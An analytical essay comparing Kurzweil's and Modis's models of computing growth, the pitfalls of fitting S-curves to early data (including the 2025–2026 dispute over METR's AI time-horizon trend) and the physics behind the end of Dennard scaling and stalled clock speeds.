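Kurzweil and Modis both expect each successive S-curve to take less time, which Kurzweil counts as acceleration and Modis as a sign that the envelope is past its midpoint. But Kurzweil expects each step to be higher than the last, while in Modis's scheme the steps shrink after the midpoint. The height of the next step is therefore better evidence of who is right than how soon it comes.

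### Kurzweil's model

Kurzweil also tried to derive accelerating growth from a few assumptions. His model has three variables: V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and time, t. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so the solution is an ordinary exponential,

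W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t),

and V, being proportional to W, grows at the same constant rate. Kurzweil wanted a rising rate, since his data showed the doubling time falling. He therefore added N, the amount spent on computing, and assumed that it too grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power per dollar:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ e^(c₄t) W.

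Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate, c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is a true double exponential, where exp[x] means e to the power x:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)].

The 2001 essay sets up this equation but solves it wrongly. Kurzweil printed the result as

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t),

where Ca, Cb, Cc and Cd are constants. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). With t squared in the exponent, the growth rate rises by the same amount every year instead of by the same percentage. That is faster than an exponential and slower than a double exponential, though the essay calls it the latter. The appendix to the 2005 book has the correct solution. It is only fair to judge him by that version: Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft,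 had criticised the essay and ignored the arguments of the book.

The corrected model still appears to overstate the effect of spending. It makes the growth rate of price-performance directly proportional to spending, so doubling spending should halve the doubling time. The book reports that the semiconductor industry's revenue grew by 18 percent a year from 1958 to 2002, which is about a 1,450-fold increase. If revenue is a reasonable stand-in for spending, the doubling time should have fallen from two years to about twelve hours, or about three days after correcting for inflation. In Kurzweil's data it fell only to one year.

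The model is also sensitive to the assumption that knowledge, W, grows at a rate exactly proportional to itself. If the rate is instead proportional to W^a, and a is even slightly above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil worked through this case and rejected it because matter and energy appear to be finite. He did not work through values of a below 1, which would apply if discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates. Growth would then be slower than any exponential. If a is one half, for example, knowledge grows only as the square of time.

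Neither version of the model includes paradigms or a ceiling. Multiplying the right-hand side of the first version by (1 − W/M), the unfilled share of the ceiling, would turn it into Modis's logistic equation. Leaving that factor out assumes that it stays close to 1 for the rest of the century, and nothing in the model supports that assumption.

### The fitted formula

Kurzweil's dates come from the formula already quoted, which is a curve fitted to the machines. For 1900 it gives 10^−5 calculations per second for $1,000, or about one a day, and for 2000 it gives 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion per second. The 3.4 in the formula means that the growth rate itself increases 3.4-fold over a century, or 1.2 percent a year. The formula has the same mathematical form as the model's solution with spending included, but for the two to match, N would have to grow by only 1.2 percent a year. The formula is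 better regarded as a description of the twentieth century than as a consequence of the model.

For 2000 and later, the essay also switches to counting the simple calculations used in neural networks, which Kurzweil took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that this brings each forecast forward by about six years. Checking the forecasts against ordinary processors is therefore a harder test than the one he set.

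### Three claims and their tests

The many-paradigms reply is easy to defend because it can mean several things. The weakest version, the successor claim, is that another paradigm arrives when one is exhausted. The steady-rate claim adds that the new paradigm keeps up the old rate of growth. Kurzweil made the rising-rate claim, that the rate of growth increases.

They lead to very different amounts of growth. The table applies the fitted formula to the 26 years since 2000. It includes two versions of the steady-rate claim, because the "old rate" could mean the rate at the end of the twentieth century or the average over the whole century.

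| Claim | Doubling time | Growth in price-performance, 2000–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising rate | 1.2 years, falling to about 10½ months | 44 million-fold |
| Steady rate, as in 2000 | 1.2 years | 3 million-fold |
| Steady rate, average of 1900–2000 | 2.1 years | 5,500-fold |
| Successor | Any | No minimum |

**The successor claim** fails if transistors stop improving and nothing else offers more computation for the money. Kurzweil expects a successor to be in niche use before the old technology reaches its limit, so having no candidates by then would already count against him. But a new technology that doubled price-performance only once in twenty years would satisfy the claim, so the claim alone can't be used to forecast a Singularity.

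**The steady-rate claim** fails if the doubling time lengthens and stays longer after a change of paradigm. The book's figures allow a more specific test. Kurzweil found that the price of a transistor had been halving every 1.6 years, and that transistors had become about a thousand times faster in thirty years, which is a doubling every three years. Together these halved the cost of a given amount of switching every 1.1 years, so about a third of the growth rate came from speed. If transistors stop getting faster and nothing makes up for it, the doubling time should rise to 1.6 years, even if transistors keep getting cheaper at the same rate.

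**The rising-rate claim** fails if the doubling time does not fall. An increase of 1.2 percent a year in the growth rate is too small to notice in a few years of data, but over 26 years it adds up to 37 percent, and total growth is then 14 times what a constant rate would give. Differences in how people price and measure computers could hide some of that, but they could hardly hide a doubling time that had lengthened to two years or more.

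The date of the Singularity depends on the rising-rate claim. In the calculation that AI Impacts reconstructed, computing for $1,000 goes from 10^17 computations per second in 2032 to Kurzweil's threshold of 10^26 about thirteen years later, in 2045. That is thirty doublings, or one every five months. Even the fitted formula is slower, with a doubling time of about nine months in 2040, though it reaches 10^26 by 2049 because it passes 10^17 in 2026, six years earlier than the other calculation. At a steady rate from 2032, computing would reach the threshold in about 2062 if it doubled every year, and in about 2092 if it doubled every two years.

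### How would anyone recognise a failure?

These tests assume that people can agree on when one paradigm has ended and another has begun. Kurzweil defines a paradigm as a method or approach to solving a problem, and gives shrinking transistors on an integrated circuit as an example. Elsewhere in the book, he also counts written language, printing and the computer as paradigms. The result of a test can depend on which scale is used, because he expects shrinking transistors to reach a limit within two decades, but expects the surge that began with the invention of the computer to continue until computation saturates our region of the universe.

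Even the boundaries between his five computing paradigms are unclear. The Robinson machine, his example for relays, also used vacuum tubes. His definition does not settle whether putting several processors on one chip starts a new paradigm or extends the fifth. The sixth, three-dimensional computing, is no clearer. The book describes the use of the third dimension as a continuum, and chips in 2001 already had up to twenty layers of material. Almost any design with more layers could count as partial confirmation, so it would be hard to say that the sixth paradigm had failed to arrive.

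The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether such trends predict anything, or whether people were connecting dots after an arbitrary selection of milestones and paradigm shifts. His question damages the successor claim more than the other two, because someone looking back over a period of growth can always find a new technique and call it the successor. Doubling times can be measured without deciding what counts as a paradigm, so the steady-rate and rising-rate claims can still be refuted.

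Kurzweil also didn't specify how long growth could stall between technologies. If a successor must already be in use when the old technology falters, there should be almost no gap. But he evidently allows some slowing, because he cited the capacity of the internet's main cables, which levelled off as one technology ran out and then accelerated with the next. In the 2001 essay he wrote that paradigm shifts now took only a few years, which suggests that he would struggle to explain a stall of more than a decade.

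At the growth rates Kurzweil had in mind, even a short stall leaves price-performance far below the trend. If it normally doubles every 1.2 years, a five-year stall leaves it 18 times below the trend, and a ten-year stall more than 300 times below. Growth would then have to run faster than before to catch up. But even the long pauses Modis expected would only halve the average growth rate, provided the steps did not shrink.

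Whether a gap opens between S-curves depends partly on when companies switch technologies. A company that waits until its technology has stopped improving will probably have no replacement ready to sell. One that switches at the inflection point, when the old technology still has half its growth to come, can start the next S-curve before the first flattens. The old and new curves may therefore overlap for years, so the technology writer's picture of a sudden replacement is misleading.

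Such switches can happen at three levels. Chips can improve, designers can combine them into faster systems, and more people can adopt the results. Each level has its own S-curves, and progress at one can make up for a slowdown at another. For instance, when a single processor stops getting faster, a system can use many at once if the work divides into enough independent pieces. Wider adoption then funds the next generation of factories, which costs more than the last.

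This makes the many-paradigms reply more plausible than a chart of transistor counts suggests, because growth no longer depends on finding a replacement for the transistor. But the levels also depend on one another. Faster chips help little if the system can't supply them with data, and sales of a faster system won't fund its successor unless enough customers have work for it. The fairest test of the reply is therefore how much computation a complete system delivers per dollar, over a period long enough to include the stalls.

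## Can early data show where growth will level off?

Modis tried to estimate computing's ceiling from its past growth, and other forecasters have since tried the same for AI. The method works reasonably well once growth has visibly slowed. Before then, a very wide range of ceilings fits the data.

It is hard to tell from early data where growth will level off, because the growth rate of a logistic curve falls only as fast as penetration rises. At 1 percent penetration, the rate is just 1 percent below its starting value, so a technology that began by doubling every 24 months would take about a week longer to double. Nobody measures computer prices precisely enough to notice that week, and a recession can change the growth rate by far more.

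### Two ceilings for the same data

The table compares two logistic curves with invented measurements of a technology's performance, made every two years with a typical error of about 10 percent. Performance grows roughly a thousandfold over twenty years. One curve has a ceiling ten times the level in year 20, and the other has a ceiling a thousand times that level.

| Year | Measured | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
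|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 4.34 | 4.36 |
| 6 | 8.33 | 8.67 | 8.65 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| 12 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 67.6 |
| 14 | 120 | 137 | 134 |
| 16 | 265 | 270 | 266 |
| 18 | 582 | 526 | 528 |
| 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,048 |
| 30 | | 7,800 | 31,000 |
| 40 | | 9,900 | 500,000 |

Both curves miss the measurements by about 8 percent on average, yet their forecasts for year 40 differ by a factor of 50. The second curve's ceiling is 100 times higher, but it fits the data equally well because its initial growth is about 1 percent slower, doubling every 2.02 years instead of every 2.00.

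This makes Modis's threshold of 13 percent penetration too optimistic. He compared the logistic curve with its matching exponential, and in this example the gap between them is 11 percent in year 20. But a forecaster doesn't know the matching exponential and has to estimate it from the same measurements. Estimating it removes more than half of the gap, and what remains is smaller than the measurement error. If the true ceiling is 10,000, measurements this rough would probably start to rule out the higher ceiling around year 24, at 31 percent penetration, when only a threefold rise is left.

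A more useful check is to plot the growth rate against the level. Dividing the logistic equation's rate of growth by X gives

(dX/dt) / X = a − (a/M) X.

For a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate plotted against the level X is a straight line that slopes downward and reaches zero at the ceiling M. For an exponential the line is flat, and for Kurzweil's double exponential the growth rate rises with X. A forecaster can therefore look for a ceiling without assuming one, by checking whether the growth rate falls as the level rises.

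Growth rates are noisier than levels because each one depends on two measurements. In the example, the growth rate over a single two-year interval is uncertain by about a fifth, while at 10 percent penetration it has fallen by only a tenth. A falling growth rate also doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. If knowledge grows as the square of time, one of the cases Kurzweil's model leaves out, it increases without limit even though its growth rate keeps falling.

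An S-curve also does not have to be logistic. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* lists several other functions with similar shapes and recommends asking what process produces the curve before trying to predict where it turns. The choice of function affects the predicted ceiling even when the inflection point has been correctly identified. The ceiling is twice the level at that point on a logistic curve, but 2.7 times that level on a Gompertz curve, another common S-curve that slows more gradually.

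Sometimes the ceiling is obvious without the early data. Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* gives the example of the share of American adults who own a smartphone, which can't exceed 100 percent. Computing power per dollar has no such maximum, apart from the very distant physical limits Kurzweil calculated.

### How large are the errors?

Modis knew about this problem and had measured it with the mathematician Alain Debecker. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), they generated artificial data from known logistic curves, added random noise and fitted new curves to the noisy data. They did this about 35,000 times, varying the amount of noise and how much of the curve the data covered. Forecasters can use the resulting tables to look up the likely error in the ceiling, steepness and midpoint.

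Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. But this requires waiting until the midpoint, when at most one doubling is left. In the simulations, errors in the ceiling and the steepness were also correlated. A fit that made the steepness 10 percent too low could make the ceiling twice as high as it should be, the same trade-off as in the example above.

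The errors grow quickly for less complete curves. Modis fitted a curve to two millennia of world population and put it at 23 percent penetration. He gave an error in the ceiling of up to 75 percent either way, with 90 percent confidence, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 440 billion people to 3 trillion. This range is too narrow, because the true penetration on that curve was far below 23 percent, and data from such an early stage contain almost no information about where growth will end.

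Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, also warned that logistic fits are biased toward low ceilings because, in his experience, fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. To compensate, he ran several fits that weighted the data differently and kept the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low ten years later, which he noted was within the expected error. Errors in his data could also be much larger than 10 percent. When he updated his curve for AIDS deaths after a decade, some of the old figures had changed by up to 80 percent.

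Those errors assume that the process is logistic. For this, Modis requires a well-defined "species" that can multiply and a limited niche for it to fill. He also excluded unprecedented events, but not events of a kind that had already happened during the period the data cover. Companies often asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He replied that competitors had done so many times before, so the curve already allowed for it. By the same reasoning, a curve fitted to a century of computing already allows for new paradigms, because four arrived during that century, but a curve fitted only to Intel's chips does not.

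### Did AI pass its midpoint in June 2025?

A 2026 dispute over AI tested these ideas unusually quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

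Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also fitted a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

The results differ mainly because the two groups measured error differently. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for early and recent models. Ge and his co-authors minimised the squared error in the time horizons themselves. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds, so a curve that put it at one minute would be wrong by a factor of more than ten but would add less than 1 to the total squared error in minutes. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's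 horizon of 173 minutes by 10 percent would add about 300.

The last few models therefore largely determine the fit, and the six years of steady exponential growth before them have very little effect on it. Over a few months, the last points lie close to a straight line on an ordinary chart. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so the fitting program puts the midpoint among those points. The logistic curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was unfair, because METR had not chosen its curve to minimise errors in minutes.

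Growth had slowed somewhat. Between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the longest horizon in the paper's data grew from 94 to 173 minutes. That is a doubling every eight months, compared with about every three and a half months for the trend since 2024. The slowdown was modest, but the logistic curve implied that growth would soon level off. Its midpoint was in June, when the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes, so its ceiling was only twice that, or about 200 minutes. The paper left out METR's estimate of 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was published in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. That estimate had a wide uncertainty range, however, with a lower end of 110 minutes.

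### A product of S-curves

The paper's second model has the same structure as the argument between Kurzweil and Modis. It treats an AI model's ability as the product of two technologies, each following its own logistic curve. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger size. The other is reasoning, meaning training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were already levelling off, and reasoning had kept overall growth looking exponential.

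Ge and his co-authors also proved a theorem about such products. They multiplied k logistic curves with equal steepness and evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), x is time and α, the spacing, is at least 2. Before any of the curves starts to level off, each grows at a rate of 1, so their product grows at a rate of k. Each time a curve passes its inflection point, the total growth rate drops by about 1. With three curves it falls from 3 to 2, then to 1, and finally to nearly 0 once the last inflection point has passed. On a logarithmic chart the product rises as a straight line, bends gradually downward and flattens.

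As with Modis's envelope curve, the flattening depends on an assumption, here that there are exactly k technologies. The theorem therefore describes what happens when innovation stops. The paper leaves the question of whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning to people who know the field. Its stated aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. It calls continued exponential growth plausible and notes that its models have more adjustable constants than METR's and that it tested them only on the data used to fit them.

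The product model's forecast levels off later than the simple curve's, staying close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

### What METR measured next

In early 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time for models' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Part of this drop came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

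Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But even 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes, is well above the ceiling implied by the simple logistic curve.

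METR's staff analysis *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined other modelling assumptions that could have inflated the time horizon estimate. Most of the reasonable alternatives lowered it.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curves relating success to task length | Up to 35% lower |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
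| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |

None of these alone brings Opus 4.6 down to 200 minutes, but they show how little the latest point on the curve can tell us about its shape, even though that point matters most for finding a ceiling. People had successfully completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the rest. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Tasks that have become too easy can also distort a trend, because models of different ability all score near the top.

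METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. METR had seen no sign of slower growth, and when a fit uses only the left side of an S-curve, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is stronger, because a process at 1 percent of its ceiling would show no sign of slowing either. The first reason therefore rules out only a nearby ceiling.

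Time horizons have another problem that computing power per dollar does not. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Measuring progress in human time may explain some of the rapid growth as models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range, and it could also explain an apparent slowdown afterwards.

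The growth rate of time horizons has proved more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted harder tasks were more skilled.

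In November 2026, METR published new results from much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast but becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the exponential trend continued for some abilities. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

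These results are evidence against a general plateau after July 2026, though a few months is a short time to detect one. They also suggest there may be no single curve to fit, because programming and judgment could level off at different times. A test of mostly programming tasks would reveal only a plateau in programming.

### Midpoints that fall in the present

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted S-curves to a longer history of AI. The field has had three waves of enthusiasm separated by two slumps, so they added together three logistic curves, one for each wave. They mainly used the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, and checked the result against the number of AI papers since 2008. They projected that the present wave, based on deep learning, would grow fastest around 2024 and fade around 2035 to 2040 unless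 a fundamental innovation arrived.

Counts of systems and papers measure how active a field is, not what its products can do. If a laboratory replaces ten specialised systems with one better general system, the count grows more slowly even though the technology has advanced. The forecast also depends mostly on the condition about innovation. A sum of logistic curves can include only waves that have already begun, so it must level off after the last one. A fit made during either of the first two waves would also have levelled off, but another wave followed each time.

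The estimated dates of fastest growth are suspicious because they fall so close to the end of the data. Jin and colleagues had data up to 2023 and found the peak in 2024. Ge and colleagues had data up to November 2025 and found the inflection point five months earlier. Modis put the peak rate of change at the present in 2002 and did so again in 2025. A low measurement or a slow year at the end of the data is enough to make a fitted logistic curve start bending there, which is the bias toward low ceilings that Modis described.

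The blogger Scott Alexander collected such cases in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they went on falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it continued. He ranked the paper by Ge and his co-authors first, because the next model released after their analysis landed far above their curve. He argued that exponential growth need not end when someone happens to analyse it, even though everyone agrees that it must end at some point.

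Alexander thinks a forecaster should ideally understand what drives a trend. Failing that, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that something will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of

t / (T + t)

of changing within the next t years. He dates the present era of AI to 2019, so T is seven, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent.

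The rule's answer depends heavily on when the trend began. METR's figures show faster growth since 2024, and counting from then gives a 50 percent chance of a change within two years. The rule also covers any change in the trend, including a speed-up. Alexander's list contains only plateaus that forecasters predicted too early. His essay includes a counterexample, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster. A complete list would also include Modis's accurate forecast for AIDS deaths.

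Defenders of S-curves also reply that an exponential forecast with no end date is certain to be wrong eventually, so a forecaster should at least give a range of dates for the end. That is reasonable, but the dates have to be based on something other than the curve. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay, bases its dates on company spending. It puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the difference to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of all their computing, it can no longer grow faster than the total. The essay therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. The explanation may be wrong, but anyone can check it against what companies spend, without waiting for growth to slow.

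### When engineers know the limit

Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of the ceiling either. Optical lithography prints circuits on silicon with light. Engineers can calculate the smallest feature it can print, which is proportional to the wavelength of the light and inversely proportional to the lens's ability to gather it. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995), the economist Rebecca Henderson described how experts nevertheless kept predicting the end of the method too early.

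The formula was correct, but the experts had treated the other parts of the system as fixed. Lens makers produced better lenses than anyone had expected, the light-sensitive coatings improved, and chipmakers learned to work with tighter tolerances. Henderson concluded that the engineers' "natural limit" partly reflected their assumptions about suppliers and customers. Modis's ceiling for Moore's law may have the same weakness, because he based it on how many more generations of chips an expert expected.

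Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis questioned whether technologies follow S-curves at all. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), they traced the performance of 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, printers, monitors and lighting. They found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump, and that rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once and sometimes never did. Under the usual theory, a new technology would start out worse than the old one, overtake it once and then level off at a higher point.

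A sample of 14 is small, and the four markets don't include processors. But if computing behaves the same way, several flat years are weak evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling, and a sudden jump is equally weak evidence that exponential growth has resumed.

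## What ended when Dennard scaling ended?

For about thirty years, making a transistor smaller also made it faster and cut the power it used. In the mid-2000s, engineers could still make transistors smaller, but doing so saved much less power, and they had to stop raising clock speeds because the chips would have overheated.

The rule takes its name from Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor shrinks by the same factor and the voltage falls with it. They also built transistors scaled down by a factor of five, and voltages and currents fell to about a fifth, as the rule predicted.

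### One generation of shrinking

The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C V² f.

C is its capacitance, which determines how much charge is needed to switch it at a given voltage. V is the supply voltage, and f is how many times it switches per second, which depends on the chip's clock speed.

Suppose a new generation cuts all lengths by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit. The capacitance falls by the same factor, and the shorter distances allow a clock 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls by a factor of 1.4, its square halves, and so does the power per transistor. Twice as many transistors each use half the power, so power per unit of area stays the same.

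The table compares this with two cases in which the voltage stays fixed. In one, designers raise the clock speed anyway, and in the other, they lower it enough to keep the chip from running hotter.

| Change in one generation | Dennard's rules | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
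| Voltage | ÷ 1.4 | same | same |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | same | ÷ 2 |
| Power per unit area | same | × 2 | same |
| Switching operations per second, per unit area | × 2.8 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |

In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) repeated Dennard's original calculation for a fixed voltage and projected that power per unit of area would rise fourfold in two generations.

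The bottom row matters most for the argument about exponential growth. With a new generation every two years, chips that followed Dennard's rules would double their switching capacity every 16 months without getting hotter. At a fixed voltage, the same doubling takes four years, even if transistors keep shrinking on schedule.

Manufacturers never followed Dennard's scaling rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traces microprocessor voltage back to the 1980s. It stayed at 5 volts for four generations, until the mid-1990s, while a switch to a lower-power type of circuit limited power use. Voltage then fell in step with transistor size for about a decade. Power per unit of area still rose about thirtyfold over the period studied, largely because designers doubled clock speeds every generation instead of raising them by a factor of 1.4.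 By the time voltage stopped falling, chips could not run much hotter.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, rises above a level called the threshold voltage. A little current still leaks through below the threshold. The supply voltage has to be well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold makes the chip slower.

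Leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. Figures from Horowitz and colleagues imply that it rises about tenfold for every 80 millivolts the threshold drops. If a threshold of 0.3 volts falls by a factor of 1.4, to 0.21 volts, each transistor leaks roughly ten times as much current when it is supposed to be off. Leakage was too small to matter while thresholds were high, but after several such reductions it became a large part of a chip's power use.

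The rate at which leakage grows depends on the heat energy of the electrons, which does not change when the transistor shrinks. Dennard and colleagues pointed this out in 1974. Cooling the chip in proportion would help, but they noted that the cold would disrupt other parts of the scaling, and a single generation would require cooling from room temperature to about −60 °C.

Supply voltages therefore levelled off at around 1 volt. Horowitz and colleagues date the start of this to the 130-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2001, and to one generation earlier for the fastest processors. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 2006 that threshold voltages had reached their best value by the 90-nanometre generation. Lowering both supply and threshold voltages further would have increased the total power needed for the same performance.

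The computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson put the end somewhat later, saying that Dennard scaling slowed markedly from 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. They looked at the power used per square millimetre, which depends on other design choices as well as voltage.

### Clock speed and single-thread performance

Clock speed flattened first. Intel canceled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of the power limit that held clock speeds near 4 gigahertz, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also names power as the main reason clock speeds stalled.

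Single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor runs one sequence of instructions, slowed less abruptly. Designers could still get more work out of each clock cycle, for example by starting several instructions at once and guessing which would come next. But wrong guesses waste energy, and most programs have a limited number of instructions that can run at the same time.

*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, a chapter in Hennessy and Patterson's textbook (2019), gives the standard figures, which come from SPEC, a collection of ordinary programs that manufacturers use to compare processors.

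| Period | Performance growth per year | Doubling time | Clock speed growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | under 2% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | under 2% |
| 2015 to about 2017 | 3.5% | 20 years | under 2% |

If performance had kept growing by 52 percent a year after 2003, it would have risen about 350-fold by 2017, but it rose only about ninefold. Even that overstates the gain from a single processor, because since 2007 the fastest results have come from software that automatically spreads some of the work over several processors.

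Clock speeds fell further behind their earlier trend. If they had kept growing by 40 percent a year from 3 gigahertz in 2003, a processor in 2026 would run at about 7,000 gigahertz. The fastest desktop processors briefly reach about 6 gigahertz. Even the overclocking record, which enthusiasts set by pushing a chip far beyond its specifications, stood at 9.1 gigahertz in March 2024, according to *All-optical computing with beyond 100-GHz clock rates* (2025).

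The textbook's figures pass the S-curve test described earlier, since the growth rate falls as the level rises. They are much less useful for finding the ceiling. Extending a line through the last two growth rates to zero gives a ceiling only about 5 percent above the 2017 level, and processors sold since then are well past that ceiling. The last rate covers only about two years, when Intel was having trouble moving to its next manufacturing process.

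### Why more cores were not a full replacement

Since about 2005, chipmakers have used the extra transistors mainly to put more processors, called cores, on each chip. This adds capacity and saves power. Two cores at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and a slower core can run at a lower voltage. Power depends on the square of the voltage, so if the voltage can drop by 20 percent, the pair uses about 36 percent less power.

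Lowering the voltage saves less power as the voltage approaches its lower limit. If designers keep adding cores after that, the chip eventually can't run all of them at full speed without overheating. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part of the chip that has to stay off.

*The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) describes a 24-core Intel server processor with a power limit of 165 watts. One core could run at 3.4 gigahertz, but all 24 together would have needed 255 watts at that speed, so they ran at 2.2 gigahertz. Hennessy estimated that a future chip with 64 cores at 4 gigahertz would need 250 watts. With a limit of 180 watts, only 46 of the cores could be on.

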